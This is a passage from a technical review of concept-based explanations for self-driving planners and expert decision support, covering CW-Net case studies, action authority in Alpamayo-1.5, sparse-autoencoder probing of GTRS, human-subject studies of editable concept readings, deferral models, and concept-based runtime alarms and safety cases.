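Kenny and colleagues describe three cases from a closed course with a safety driver. In one, the car stopped near parked cars. In another, it repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an account of the project, Motional engineer Tomov (2026) attributes the error to the planner's training data.

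Removing the cone was a good experiment because it ruled out the driver's explanation, but it did not confirm the display's. At 23% precision, false reports of "approaching stopped vehicle" are common, so this one could have appeared while something else stopped the car. A direct test would set that value to "absent" for every candidate and check whether the planner then chose to drive on. The preprint reports no such interventions.

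The third case involved a cyclist. The car stopped each time it approached the cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was reacting. The display suggested that it was not, and the driver became more cautious. Follow-up analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision and that a separate safety system had braked.

The published accounts differ on what went wrong. MIT News reports that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", while Tomov writes that the vehicle detected the cyclist but the planner did not use that detection in its decisions. Both can be right if "the model" means only the planner. An engineer needs to know which part MIT News means, because perception and planning faults need different repairs.

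A missing reading is also weak evidence by itself. At 77% recall, the display omits a concept that is present about a quarter of the time. The driver's new caution turned out to be justified, but only the analysis of the braking system established the cause.

The researchers dropped a fourth event because the fault was in the trajectory generator. A layer that ranks candidate trajectories cannot show that the generator failed to produce a good one.

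An online study of 120 people supported the idea that the explanations help. The 2026 version added online studies with recordings from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations in these studies significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Better predictions help a safety driver, who can brake earlier if they expect the planner to ignore a cyclist.

However, a display could help people predict the car's behaviour without faithfully explaining it. Correlating with the behaviour would be enough, at least in conditions like those in the study. In the parked-car case, the display only correlated with the car's behaviour, because the car was running a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier worked alongside the original planner and had no influence on its choice.

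### Are the explanations causally faithful?

MIT News quotes Kenny calling CW-Net "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". This is partly right for the version with the concept layer in the decision path, because the new reward layer receives only the concept values, so the choice between candidates must be based on them. But jointly trained soft values can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

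The ranking results suggest that the concept values carry more information than yes-or-no answers would. Kenny and colleagues used eight to ten values to rank the 146 candidates, with a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95. Singling out one candidate from 146 takes log₂ 146, or about 7.2 bits. Eight yes-or-no values can hold 8 bits, but only if each splits the candidates evenly and independently of the others. On an empty road, no candidate passes close to a cyclist or approaches a stopped vehicle, so each of those two concepts has the same true value for all 146. The planner must still rank a smooth path in its lane above a swerve.

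Some of the additional detail is probably harmless. A higher value for "approaching stopped vehicle" may just mean that the path gets closer to the vehicle, as an operator would assume. The rest could encode smoothness, lane position or anything else the old reward layer used, which an operator couldn't tell from the concept's name.

Leakage could explain why the system drives well despite imprecise concepts, but so could errors that cancel out. If a false "close to cyclist" raised that concept's value by the same amount for every candidate, a linear reward layer would change all 146 scores equally, and the ranking would stay the same.

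The preprint reports no measure of leakage, so its results cannot distinguish these explanations. An easy first test would be to enter CW-Net's own yes-or-no answers, as in the robot benchmark, and count how many choices change.

Even without any leakage, the claim would cover only one stage of the system. Perception and the generator both come before the concept layer, and the safety rules are outside it. If perception misses an object, the readings can faithfully describe a decision based on incorrect information about the road. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but in the cyclist case in the same article, the backup system braked. An operator's display would need to show which component gave the braking command as well as which concepts were active.

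### A hazard can be present in the model and absent from the plan

In the cyclist case, the car had the information it needed, but its planner did not act on it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found the same pattern inside a single network, Alpamayo-1.5. This vision-language-action model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and produces a trajectory. It has no concept bottleneck, and its design does not force the trajectory to follow from the written reasoning, though an operator might read that reasoning as an explanation.

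A model may drive into an obstacle for three reasons. It may have no internal trace of the obstacle, it may be unable to produce a plan that stops in time, or it may have the information and the ability but give the obstacle too little influence on the plan. Cercola and colleagues define this influence, which they call action authority, as

Δ = D(q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e)).

Here o₁ and o₀ are the observations with and without the obstacle, e is the car's recent motion, q is the model's distribution of trajectories, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The motion is the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the obstacle.

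The researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear classifier detected the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the image with an AUC of 0.998, yet 58.1% of the planned trajectories hit it. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

These trajectories were single plans, but the model also failed to correct itself when it could keep replanning. In another simulator, the researchers placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes and let the model drive. Front collisions rose from about one rollout in four to about four in five, although gentle braking (at most 1.4 m/s²) would have been enough to avoid the car. They also tested scenes in which a car already ahead stopped. In the 24 where the model had to brake to avoid a collision,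 it slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit the car in 13.

The model's plans mostly followed the car's speed. In 273 recorded real scenes, the distance it planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with the current speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object ahead. Most of those objects were parked at the kerb and required no braking, so these results show what the plan depends on, but not how often it would cause a crash. In a separate set of 120 clips, removing the record of the car's motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

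The written reasoning had even less effect. The researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance grew by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so the test does not isolate the effect of the text. But an operator who read "stop" in nearly every case would have had no reason to expect that the plan had barely changed.

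Senna, another driving model, gives its driving decisions in words. It decided to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle, even though it often described the vehicle when there was one. Cercola and colleagues note that the models they tested differ in too many ways for the tests to establish a common cause.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a small network that received information about the car's own motion but none about the road. It matched leading planners on two standard measures, the distance from the recorded path and the collision rate. These measures score a plan against a recording, and on most recorded roads a plan to continue as before will do well. A planner with a concept layer could therefore keep good scores even if its hazard concepts had almost no influence on the plan. Recorded drives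 rarely include a test of that influence, because human drivers seldom head straight for a stationary obstacle.

### Giving the hazard control over the plan

Cercola and colleagues then checked whether Alpamayo-1.5 was able to stop at all. The model builds a trajectory by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. Without retraining the model, they added a correction to each step:

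xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − ηₖ∇E(xₖ).

The middle term is the model's own refinement of the trajectory xₖ. The last term pushes the trajectory towards a lower value of E, a penalty that grows as the plan goes further past a safe stopping point. The weight ηₖ sets how strongly it pushes.

The researchers first calculated the stopping point from the obstacle's exact position, which a real car would not have. They then estimated it from the model's image code, using small readouts trained to do this. The table shows the share of planned trajectories that hit the obstacle.

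| Source of the obstacle's position | First six sites | Six new sites |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact position | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Readout from averaged image code | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| Readout that keeps spatial detail | 16.3% | 11.7% |

When the model was given the exact position, all the remaining failures at the first six sites came from obstacles 8 metres away, where there was sometimes no room to stop. About a quarter of the original 58.1% may therefore have been unavoidable. In the scenes with a braking car, the correction cut collisions from 13 in 24 to none, so the model was already able to stop in time if it had the right position.

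The last two rows show that the model already contained much of the missing information, and that the results depend on how a readout extracts it. At the first six sites, the averaged readout did well on obstacles but shortened the planned distance on clear roads by 4.6 metres. At new sites, it overestimated short distances, including those to some nearby hazards.

Neither readout worked unchanged in the second simulator. After retraining on images from that simulator, a readout could distinguish a vehicle from an empty road, but it was much worse at distinguishing a stopped vehicle blocking the lane from one driving ahead. Only the stopped vehicle calls for an emergency stop, so a display that labelled both "vehicle ahead" would be correct but would not help the car or the operator decide when to brake.

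All the obstacles in these experiments were artificial, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often such a car would crash on real roads. The experiments are better evidence about the mechanism. Recovering a hazard from a network's internal representation with a classifier shows only that the information is available there, and Cercola and colleagues claim no more than that. The parallel version of CW-Net had the same limitation.

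### Tracing a concept to the scores it changes

A probe tests whether a chosen concept is present in the network. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) instead looked for whatever concepts the planner had already learned. They worked with GTRS and iPAD, two planners that each use a single trained network to score candidate trajectories from camera images.

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage. This is a small network that rewrites an internal code as a list of units, most of which are zero for any given input. The version they chose for GTRS had 256 units, with at most 64 active at once, and preserved 99.5% of the variation in the original code. People then named the units by looking at the scenes that activated them most. Unlike in a concept bottleneck, these names are later interpretations, and Motzkus and Bernhard accept that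 some units may have no clear meaning.

They measure how active a unit is separately from how much it contributes to a decision. In one scene, a unit that responds to yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, presumably because a left turn was possible, but it counted against the selected trajectory, which went straight. A display of the most active concepts would have put this one near the top, as if it were a reason for the decision.

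To measure a unit's influence more directly, the researchers replace its value with its average over the dataset:

influence of unit i on score s = average of |s(z) − s(z with zᵢ set to its average)|,

where z is the full list of unit values. The result is zero if the score ignores the unit, however active the unit may be. This is a test of the kind that CW-Net's "approaching stopped vehicle" still needs.

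GTRS predicts several partial scores, such as collision avoidance, progress and compliance with traffic lights. Units for "car ahead" influenced all of them. The influence on collision avoidance and progress makes sense, but the researchers attribute the link with traffic lights to a correlation in the data, since a car stopped close ahead is often waiting at a light. An operator who saw "car ahead" would not guess that it also affected the traffic-light score. That score is also at its maximum when there is no light in the scene, so an operator cannot tell from a high value whether the planner has seen a green light or no light at all.

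In the planner iPAD, removing the rear camera image left the units unchanged. If its display included a concept such as "vehicle approaching from behind", the readings for that concept would have to come from something other than the view behind the car.

Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard permanently set three GTRS units to zero and tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. Higher scores are better.

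| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the planner's overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, but the edited planner scored higher than both. The edit changed what the planner did, so the units influenced the driving. A probe alone could not have shown this influence.

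The evidence for correcting a planner through meaningful concepts is weaker. The researchers zeroed three units, choosing one because it had a negative influence on several scores and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. They did not give any of the three a human-readable name, so an operator could not have found the fault by reading a display. Progress fell by about 16%, and a more cautious car will naturally commit fewer violations. The researchers also did not compare the result with zeroing three other units, so we don't know how much of the gain was specific to the ones they chose. Because the change applies to every scene, it is a repair for an engineer to test before deployment rather than one for a driver to make on the road.

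### What developers pass to the planner

Some driving systems already have an interface that people can read, because perception and planning are separate components. For example, the open-source driving software Autoware includes a learned planner called Diffusion Planner. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the planner's inputs are the car's own state, the map, the route, tracked objects and traffic light states. GTRS, iPAD and Alpamayo-1.5 instead carry learned image features through to the trajectory, with no complete list of objects in between.

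A list of tracked objects works much like a concept layer, but it holds positions and speeds instead of yes-or-no answers. Training perception separately from the planner guards against leakage here too. An engineer can also test the planner without reconstructing a whole scene, by deleting a cyclist from the list and running the planner again to see whether the cyclist affects the path. In the Motional case, a test like this could have exposed the planner's fault before the car went near a cyclist.

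The list still does not show which of its entries the planner used. Autoware's planner also receives the car's own motion, so it could learn to rely on current speed, as Alpamayo-1.5 did. And the planner cannot brake for an obstacle missing from the list, like the mattress in the road.

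## Do people judge and correct better with concept readings?

Unlike the simulated expert in the 2020 experiments, a person who corrects a live decision must notice that a reading is wrong, know the right value and decide whether to believe the new output. Few experiments have tested whether people can do this. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, describes two such experiments, with 705 participants in total.

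### Phishing emails and sparrows

In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right about eight of them. The model used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails and "striped chest" and "white throat" for the birds.

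The researchers compared four levels of support. The table gives the share of items that participants classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concept readings | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concept readings | 83% | 83% |

In the email experiment, all three supported groups did significantly better than the unaided group, but in the bird experiment only the two groups that saw concept readings did. The supported groups did not differ significantly from one another in either experiment, so the evidence that concept readings help more than an answer alone is weak.

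A participant who copied the model's answer every time would have scored 80%, only about three points below people with the full display. Everyone gave their own final answer, so every supported group could override the model. Letting people edit the readings as well added at most one point.

For oversight, the most important items are the ones the model got wrong. On the emails it got wrong, people who saw fixed readings were correct 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. They did not do significantly better than people who worked without the model.

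With the birds, the readings gave no such protection. Judging from the overall figures, unaided participants were right about roughly 70% of these pictures, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer, 50% for those with fixed readings and 60% for those with editable readings. Each person saw only two such pictures and none of these differences is statistically significant, but it is possible that a display makes a wrong answer more convincing.

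### Which readings people changed

Participants with editable readings changed wrong ones more often than right ones.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right readings changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never edited | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |

People could therefore tell, to some extent, where the encoder had erred, but they left at least two thirds of its errors uncorrected. They did better with the birds, probably because those concepts are easier to check. Two of the researchers, labelling the items independently, agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Some of the changes to correct readings may have been experiments, because the instructions invited people to click on a feature and see whether the model's answer changed.

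Editing concept readings was associated with better answers only for the birds. Participants answered correctly on 88% of the pictures where they changed a reading and 79% of the others. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The bird task was favourable to corrections because the head classified all 59 test pictures of the two species correctly when given the true concept values.

Excluding the 30 people who never edited a bird reading raised the interactive group's accuracy from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer, though only just (p = 0.049). It is the best result for interactive concepts in the two experiments, but the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. The exclusion removes the least active third of one group and keeps everyone in the other, including people who would not have used editing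 buttons if given them.

Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the gain. They doubt it explains all of it, because the same exclusion did not improve results as much with the emails. But motivation may matter more when people have to learn two unfamiliar birds than when they read emails.

A comparison that allows for differences between participants is more persuasive. Among people who edited at least once, the odds of a right answer were 2.9 times higher on the pictures where they edited. This does not prove that editing caused the difference, since people may edit most when they already see the features clearly.

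The bird experiment also lost 209 of its 551 recruits, 196 of them because they failed an attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the unaided group. The people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was.

Wrong readings may also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, participants who could not edit the readings tended to follow the model's correct answers less often when more readings were wrong. Those who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and neither group's trend was significant on its own.

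### Tests with dermatology experts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All 12 could see and edit the model's 22 concept readings, and half also saw saliency maps. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly.

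Seven of the doctors made 93 edits to the concept readings. The edits generally made the readings more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 changed a diagnosis. This fits the earlier finding that accurate corrections can fail to help or even do harm. Doctors who edited were right 78.6% of the time, and those who did not were right 78.0% of the time.

Doctors agreed with the model in 82% of the 88 diagnoses they made without editing anything. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, because the model was right on only 70% of all the images. But if the doctors edited mainly where the model was wrong, its accuracy on the images they left alone would have been higher than 70%. The study also had no group without AI support and none that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show whether the system helped the doctors.

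The same researchers split 104 people, mostly university staff and students, into eight groups of 13 and had them play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. With an accurate model, players who also saw concept readings, such as the total value of their hand, chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw only the suggestion. With a deliberately less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. Taken together, these gains were significant on a one-sided test.

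Editing brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so. Every player started with one game without the model, but no group played without it throughout, so practice could explain some of the apparent benefit of AI support. Bogani and colleagues add that using sliders to correct yes-or-no facts may have confused players.

A larger study of specialists gives more encouraging results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis, then judged the same images again with explanations that named established features of melanomas and moles and marked their locations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

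Individual results varied widely around the average, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Because the explanations always came second, some of the improvement may come from seeing the images twice. The dermatologists could not edit the features, so the result supports showing concept-like explanations but provides no evidence about corrections.

### How many concepts can people handle?

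In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people online and asked them to mark which concepts were present in photographs of scenes. Each group chose from a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts.

| Concepts on the list | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
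| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

Participants also saw how the concepts counted towards each of four possible answers, and predicted which answer the model would give. If they had chosen the answer that their own concept selections favoured, they would have been right 63% to 65% of the time with any of the three lists. A fourth group, which saw example pictures for each answer instead of concepts, was right 60% of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds per picture. There was no comparison group without an explanation.

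Ramaswamy and colleagues offered participants a choice of explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and showed them how accurate each was. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the researchers recommend staying below 32. That limit reflects what people will accept, but recognition was already worse at 16 concepts than at 8.

Checking readings that the model has filled in is easier than starting from a blank list, and may be faster. But a filled-in list also suggests answers to the operator, so the figures cannot show how many of the model's errors an operator would catch. The participants were also not experts, and a radiologist may well recognise medical features more reliably than an online worker recognises objects in a room.

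### Letting the model ask for help

A model could select which readings a person should check, so that the person does not have to find the errors. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that does this and allows for the person's mistakes. Each concept predictor can output "present", "absent" or "defer to the human". If it defers, the person supplies the concept's value. The head then uses the predicted and human-supplied values together, and can also defer the final decision to the person.

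A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking costs an extra amount λ, between 0 and 1. The model should therefore ask when

λ + P(person is wrong) < P(model is wrong).

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about "pedestrian present" and the penalty for querying the operator, λ, is 0.05. If the operator would be wrong 10% of the time, querying has an expected loss of 0.15, which is less than 0.30, so the model queries the operator. If darkness raises the operator's error rate to 30%, the expected loss of querying rises to 0.35 and the model uses its own prediction.

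The model learns this rule from examples that include the true values and a person's answers. Training rewards the right answer, and also rewards "ask the human" when the person was right. The researchers proved that minimising their training loss gives the best policy for these costs if the encoder and head are trained separately and the concept predictors share no adjustable parameters.

How often the model defers to an expert depends heavily on λ. On artificial data with perfect experts, it deferred every final decision when λ was well below 0.05. It made 30% of the final decisions itself when λ was 0.05 and 83% when λ was 0.15.

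Asking people can make up for an incomplete concept list. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the 16 concepts could not separate some classes, such as deer and cats. With no penalty for asking, the model passed 18% of the final decisions to people, and the combined accuracy was 98.4%. With the penalty, λ, set to 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary bottleneck's. The experiment used recorded human answers for the final decisions but assumed that people never err on the concepts.

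On the bird photographs, the researchers instead simulated fallible answers, using the original annotators' own uncertainty. With these answers, a model that could pass concepts to a person had no advantage over one that could pass on only the final decision. For one picture of a sparrow, the model asked about only five of the 112 concepts, including some that described parts partly hidden by grass, and the answers corrected its prediction of the species. Such successes were not enough to raise average accuracy.

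Pugnana and colleagues used only recorded or simulated answers, so nobody had to respond to a request in real time. They also assume that asking about a concept has the same downside as asking about the final decision. In a car, the downside of asking grows as an obstacle gets closer, and an operator's error rate can change over a long shift.

*DeCoDe* (2025), which proposes another deferral method, warns against treating the human as a safe fallback, because people differ in expertise and in how well they know the task. Deferral also doesn't help when a model misreads a foggy scene with high confidence, because the model won't pass the case to a person.

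### What carries over to safety operators

Some of these findings probably apply to drivers and radiologists too: visible features are easier to check than vague ones, long lists take time, and some people will never use an editing control. The accuracy gains are less likely to apply because their working conditions are so different.

Participants judged still items one at a time and needed 17 seconds to go through eight concepts. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 240 metres in that time. A radiologist has more time for each scan, so the experiments are a better guide to reading medical scans than to driving.

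**Rare failures.** Bogani and colleagues showed each participant one wrong answer in every five, but a system fit for the road would err far less often. Suppose 3% of readings are wrong, as in the 2020 bird models, and operators edit at the same rates as the participants in the bird experiment. Out of 1,000 readings, they would correct 10 of the 30 wrong ones and make nearly 50 of the 970 right ones wrong. At those rates, editing makes the display more accurate only if more than about 13% of the readings are wrong. People might edit a more accurate model's readings less often, but no experiment has tested this.

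Ten items are too few to test whether a person can stay alert for hours. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* explains that prolonged passive monitoring weakens attention, and that people may come to trust a system more when it rarely needs help. This matters in practice because around 28% of new vehicles worldwide in 2024 had a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

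According to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers who supervise such systems with their hands off the wheel look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at areas that matter for safety. A concept display would compete for the same glances.

Taking over is also difficult in itself. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues. Drivers who took over from automatic steering swerved further from their path and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along. A driver who learns from a display that the car has missed a cyclist still faces this difficulty.

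*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains that people who rely too much on automation make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gives no warning. A concept display can lead to both. A driver may brake needlessly if the display wrongly shows "yes" for "pedestrian present", or fail to brake if it wrongly shows "no".

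The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues of commission errors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what appeared to be a new AI system. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
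|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers chose the errors and made them far more common than they would be in a hospital, so these figures do not estimate how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. They show that expertise only partly protects radiologists from being misled by AI. A warning may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

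The radiologists in the mammogram test saw a suggested category but no concept readings, so the test can't show whether readings would have protected them. In experiments by Bogani and colleagues, readings helped people resist wrong answers about emails but not about birds. The CW-Net tests showed a concept display to a safety driver, but they were a few case studies on a closed course.

A convincing test would use long sessions in a driving simulator or at a radiologist's workstation, with errors rare enough that people stop expecting them. It would randomly assign some operators to an editable concept display and others to a plain output with an override button, then compare missed errors, needless corrections and response times.

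## Can concept readings support alarms and a safety case?

A program could monitor concept readings continuously and sound an alarm when they make no sense. The readings could also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Costa de Araujo and colleagues explored both uses with their traffic-sign model, which they designed as part of a construction-zone assistant for highways.

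### From a vague requirement to checkable ones

When the assistant recognises a roadwork sign, it hands control back to the driver, so the dangerous error is a missed sign. The basic safety requirement is that the assistant detects roadwork signs. Engineers can make this more specific by setting a minimum recall (the share of roadwork signs detected) and a minimum precision. But a network could meet both minimums by relying on the wrong features.

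Concepts make a more detailed requirement possible. The researchers sorted their 43 concepts into five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. They then added a requirement for each of the four concepts that make up a roadwork sign, "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction-site symbol":

"yes" readings for the concept ÷ pictures of roadwork signs ≥ θ.

If only the symbol falls short of the threshold θ, the engineers know what to work on.

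The researchers leave θ open, and a developer could easily set it too low. Suppose each of the four concepts has a recall of 99%. The share of roadwork signs with at least one wrong reading could then range from 1%, if the errors all fall on the same pictures, to 4%, if they never overlap. The concept labels, like those for the birds, also describe types rather than individual pictures. A network that inferred the symbol from the rest of the sign would therefore meet the requirement even when mud covered the symbol.

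The concept model was less accurate than an ordinary network. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained it sequentially, with hard (yes-or-no) concepts, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Its accuracy averaged 97.3%, compared with 99.1% for a network built like the encoder. In their best runs, the concept model reached 98.2% and the ordinary network 99.6%. The concept model's average recall for roadwork signs was also about two points lower. The researchers attribute the lower performance to the yes-or-no values and a lack of fine-tuning.

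On average, the concept model made nearly three times as many errors as the ordinary network. An alarm would have to catch about two thirds of them just to bring unnoticed errors down to the ordinary network's total.

### Where the evidence enters the argument

The researchers based their safety case on a general template by Burton and Herd, in which five goals support the main claim that the system meets its safety requirements.

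| Supporting goal | What the concept model contributes | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | A description of every sign by its concepts | Pedestrians are much harder to describe this way |
| The data are sufficient | Labels that show which features the data cover | The labels ignore dirt, shadow and hidden parts |
| The design suits the task | A readable layer on which developers can impose rules | More errors than an ordinary network |
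| Tests demonstrate the performance | Recall for each concept, and a count of wrong readings per picture | The encoder may infer one concept from another |
| The system handles faults in operation | Rules that flag impossible readings | Many errors break no rule |

For the fourth goal, the researchers also compared concept errors with output errors. The model got every concept and the sign right in 12,288 of 12,630 test pictures. In 285, it got the sign and at least one concept wrong, and in 57 it got the sign right despite a wrong concept. It never got the sign wrong when all the concepts were right.

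This last result is weaker evidence of coherence than they take it to be. The head receives only yes-or-no values, so all pictures of a given sign with correct readings give it the same input. The zero shows that the head learned the right answer for 43 combinations, but not how the encoder arrived at its readings.

### Which errors break a rule?

The runtime rules require exactly one main colour and one shape, and allow at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. The researchers did not measure how many errors these rules catch, but they published four pictures with wrong readings, and anyone can check those readings against the rules.

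| True sign | Model's output | Wrong readings | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | 1 | None |
| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | None |
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | Two |
| End of 80 km/h limit | Correct | 1 | None |

The rules catch the priority sign because the model found no colour or shape for it, but they miss the roadwork sign, the most important error for the assistant, because the model's readings for it match a valid yield sign.

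A better concept list could expose that error. A rule can catch every case of one wrong reading only if any two valid signs differ in at least two concepts. Roadwork and yield signs differ in only one on this list, which omits that the roadwork triangle points up and the yield triangle points down. If the list included "points up" and a rule required each set of readings to match a real sign, the rule would catch a missed roadwork symbol, because an upward triangle without a symbol matches no sign. The ice warning error is harder to catch because its seven wrong readings together describe a complete "keep right" sign.

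The same examples undermine one of the proposed safety metrics. Costa de Araujo and colleagues use the number of wrong readings (the Hamming distance) to indicate how severe a failure is, but the missed roadwork sign scores 1, the lowest score an error can have.

Rules for whole driving scenes have a different problem, which is that models break them too often. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, added 243 logical rules to a set of labelled driving scenes, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), six leading models of the time broke the rules more than 90% of the time, so an alarm based on those rules would have sounded almost constantly.

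Giunchiglia and colleagues also showed that developers can build models that are guaranteed to obey the rules and that perform better. But such a model can never set off a rule-based alarm, even when it makes a mistake such as reading a red light only as green, because its output still obeys the rules.

### Alarms for missed pedestrians

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) builds an alarm on the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. The alarm works with detectors that are already trained.

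1. Small add-on models read one of the detector's internal layers and mark where they find an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle.
2. At each pixel, the alarm compares a, the strength of the evidence for a body part, with b, the detector's confidence that a person is there. One version computes a × (1 − b).
3. It averages this value over small windows and sounds if any window exceeds a threshold.

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the value is 0.72, which suggests that the detector has detected a limb but not the person or animal it belongs to.

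The researchers tested the alarm on everyday photographs with two detectors. For the weaker one, EfficientDet, a sensitive setting caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were justified. However, the published scores imply that about 58% of the images were faulty, so an alarm that went off for every image would have been justified nearly as often. The sensitive setting would also have set off the alarm for roughly nine in ten fault-free images. With a stricter threshold, at least 95% of alarms were justified, but the alarm caught only about one in ten faulty images.

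A second rule, that every person must have a body part, was meant to catch detections of people who weren't there. For the stronger detector, Mask R-CNN, the rule had an AUC of 0.93 but a best F1 score of only 0.25. These false detections made up 1.6% of the total, and when errors are that rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

More recent alarms use vision-language models. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) translates an image classifier's internal representation into the one used by the vision-language model CLIP. It then compares 18 concepts in pairs, checking, for example, whether "wheels" scores higher than "ears". The alarm sounds if the pattern of results is closer to the patterns for past errors than to those for past correct answers.

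The alarm caught 16% of the errors overall and flagged 5% of the correct answers. The test contained only about 40 errors, and results varied widely between classes. For horses and similar animals, the alarm caught half of the errors but flagged 92% of the correct answers. The class figures do not average to the overall figures, and the paper does not explain why.

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses CLIP both to classify pictures and to check the result. If CLIP labels a picture "camel", the highest-scoring concepts should be camel features such as "humps on back". A mixture of features from several classes suggests an error. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers set the alarm to let through 95% of correct answers, and it also let through 69% to 72% of wrong ones. An alarm that used only CLIP's confidence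 in the class name let through 73% to 74% of wrong answers, so the concepts made little difference.

### When the alarm shares an encoder with the system

All three alarms take their evidence from the network that they check. Schwalbe and colleagues' formula shows the weakness of this arrangement. If a pedestrian in dark clothes leaves no trace in the detector's internal layers, the evidence for a limb is close to 0, and so is a × (1 − b). The alarm stays silent in the case where the detector has failed most completely. In general,

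P(unnoticed error) = P(error) × P(no alarm | error).

Testing an alarm on ordinary pictures does not reveal how often it misses the pedestrians that the system also misses. Suppose the system misses 1% of pedestrians and the alarm misses 5%. If the two failed independently, both would miss 0.05% of pedestrians. If they share an encoder and the alarm misses 70% of the pedestrians that the system misses, both would miss 0.7%, which is 14 times as many.

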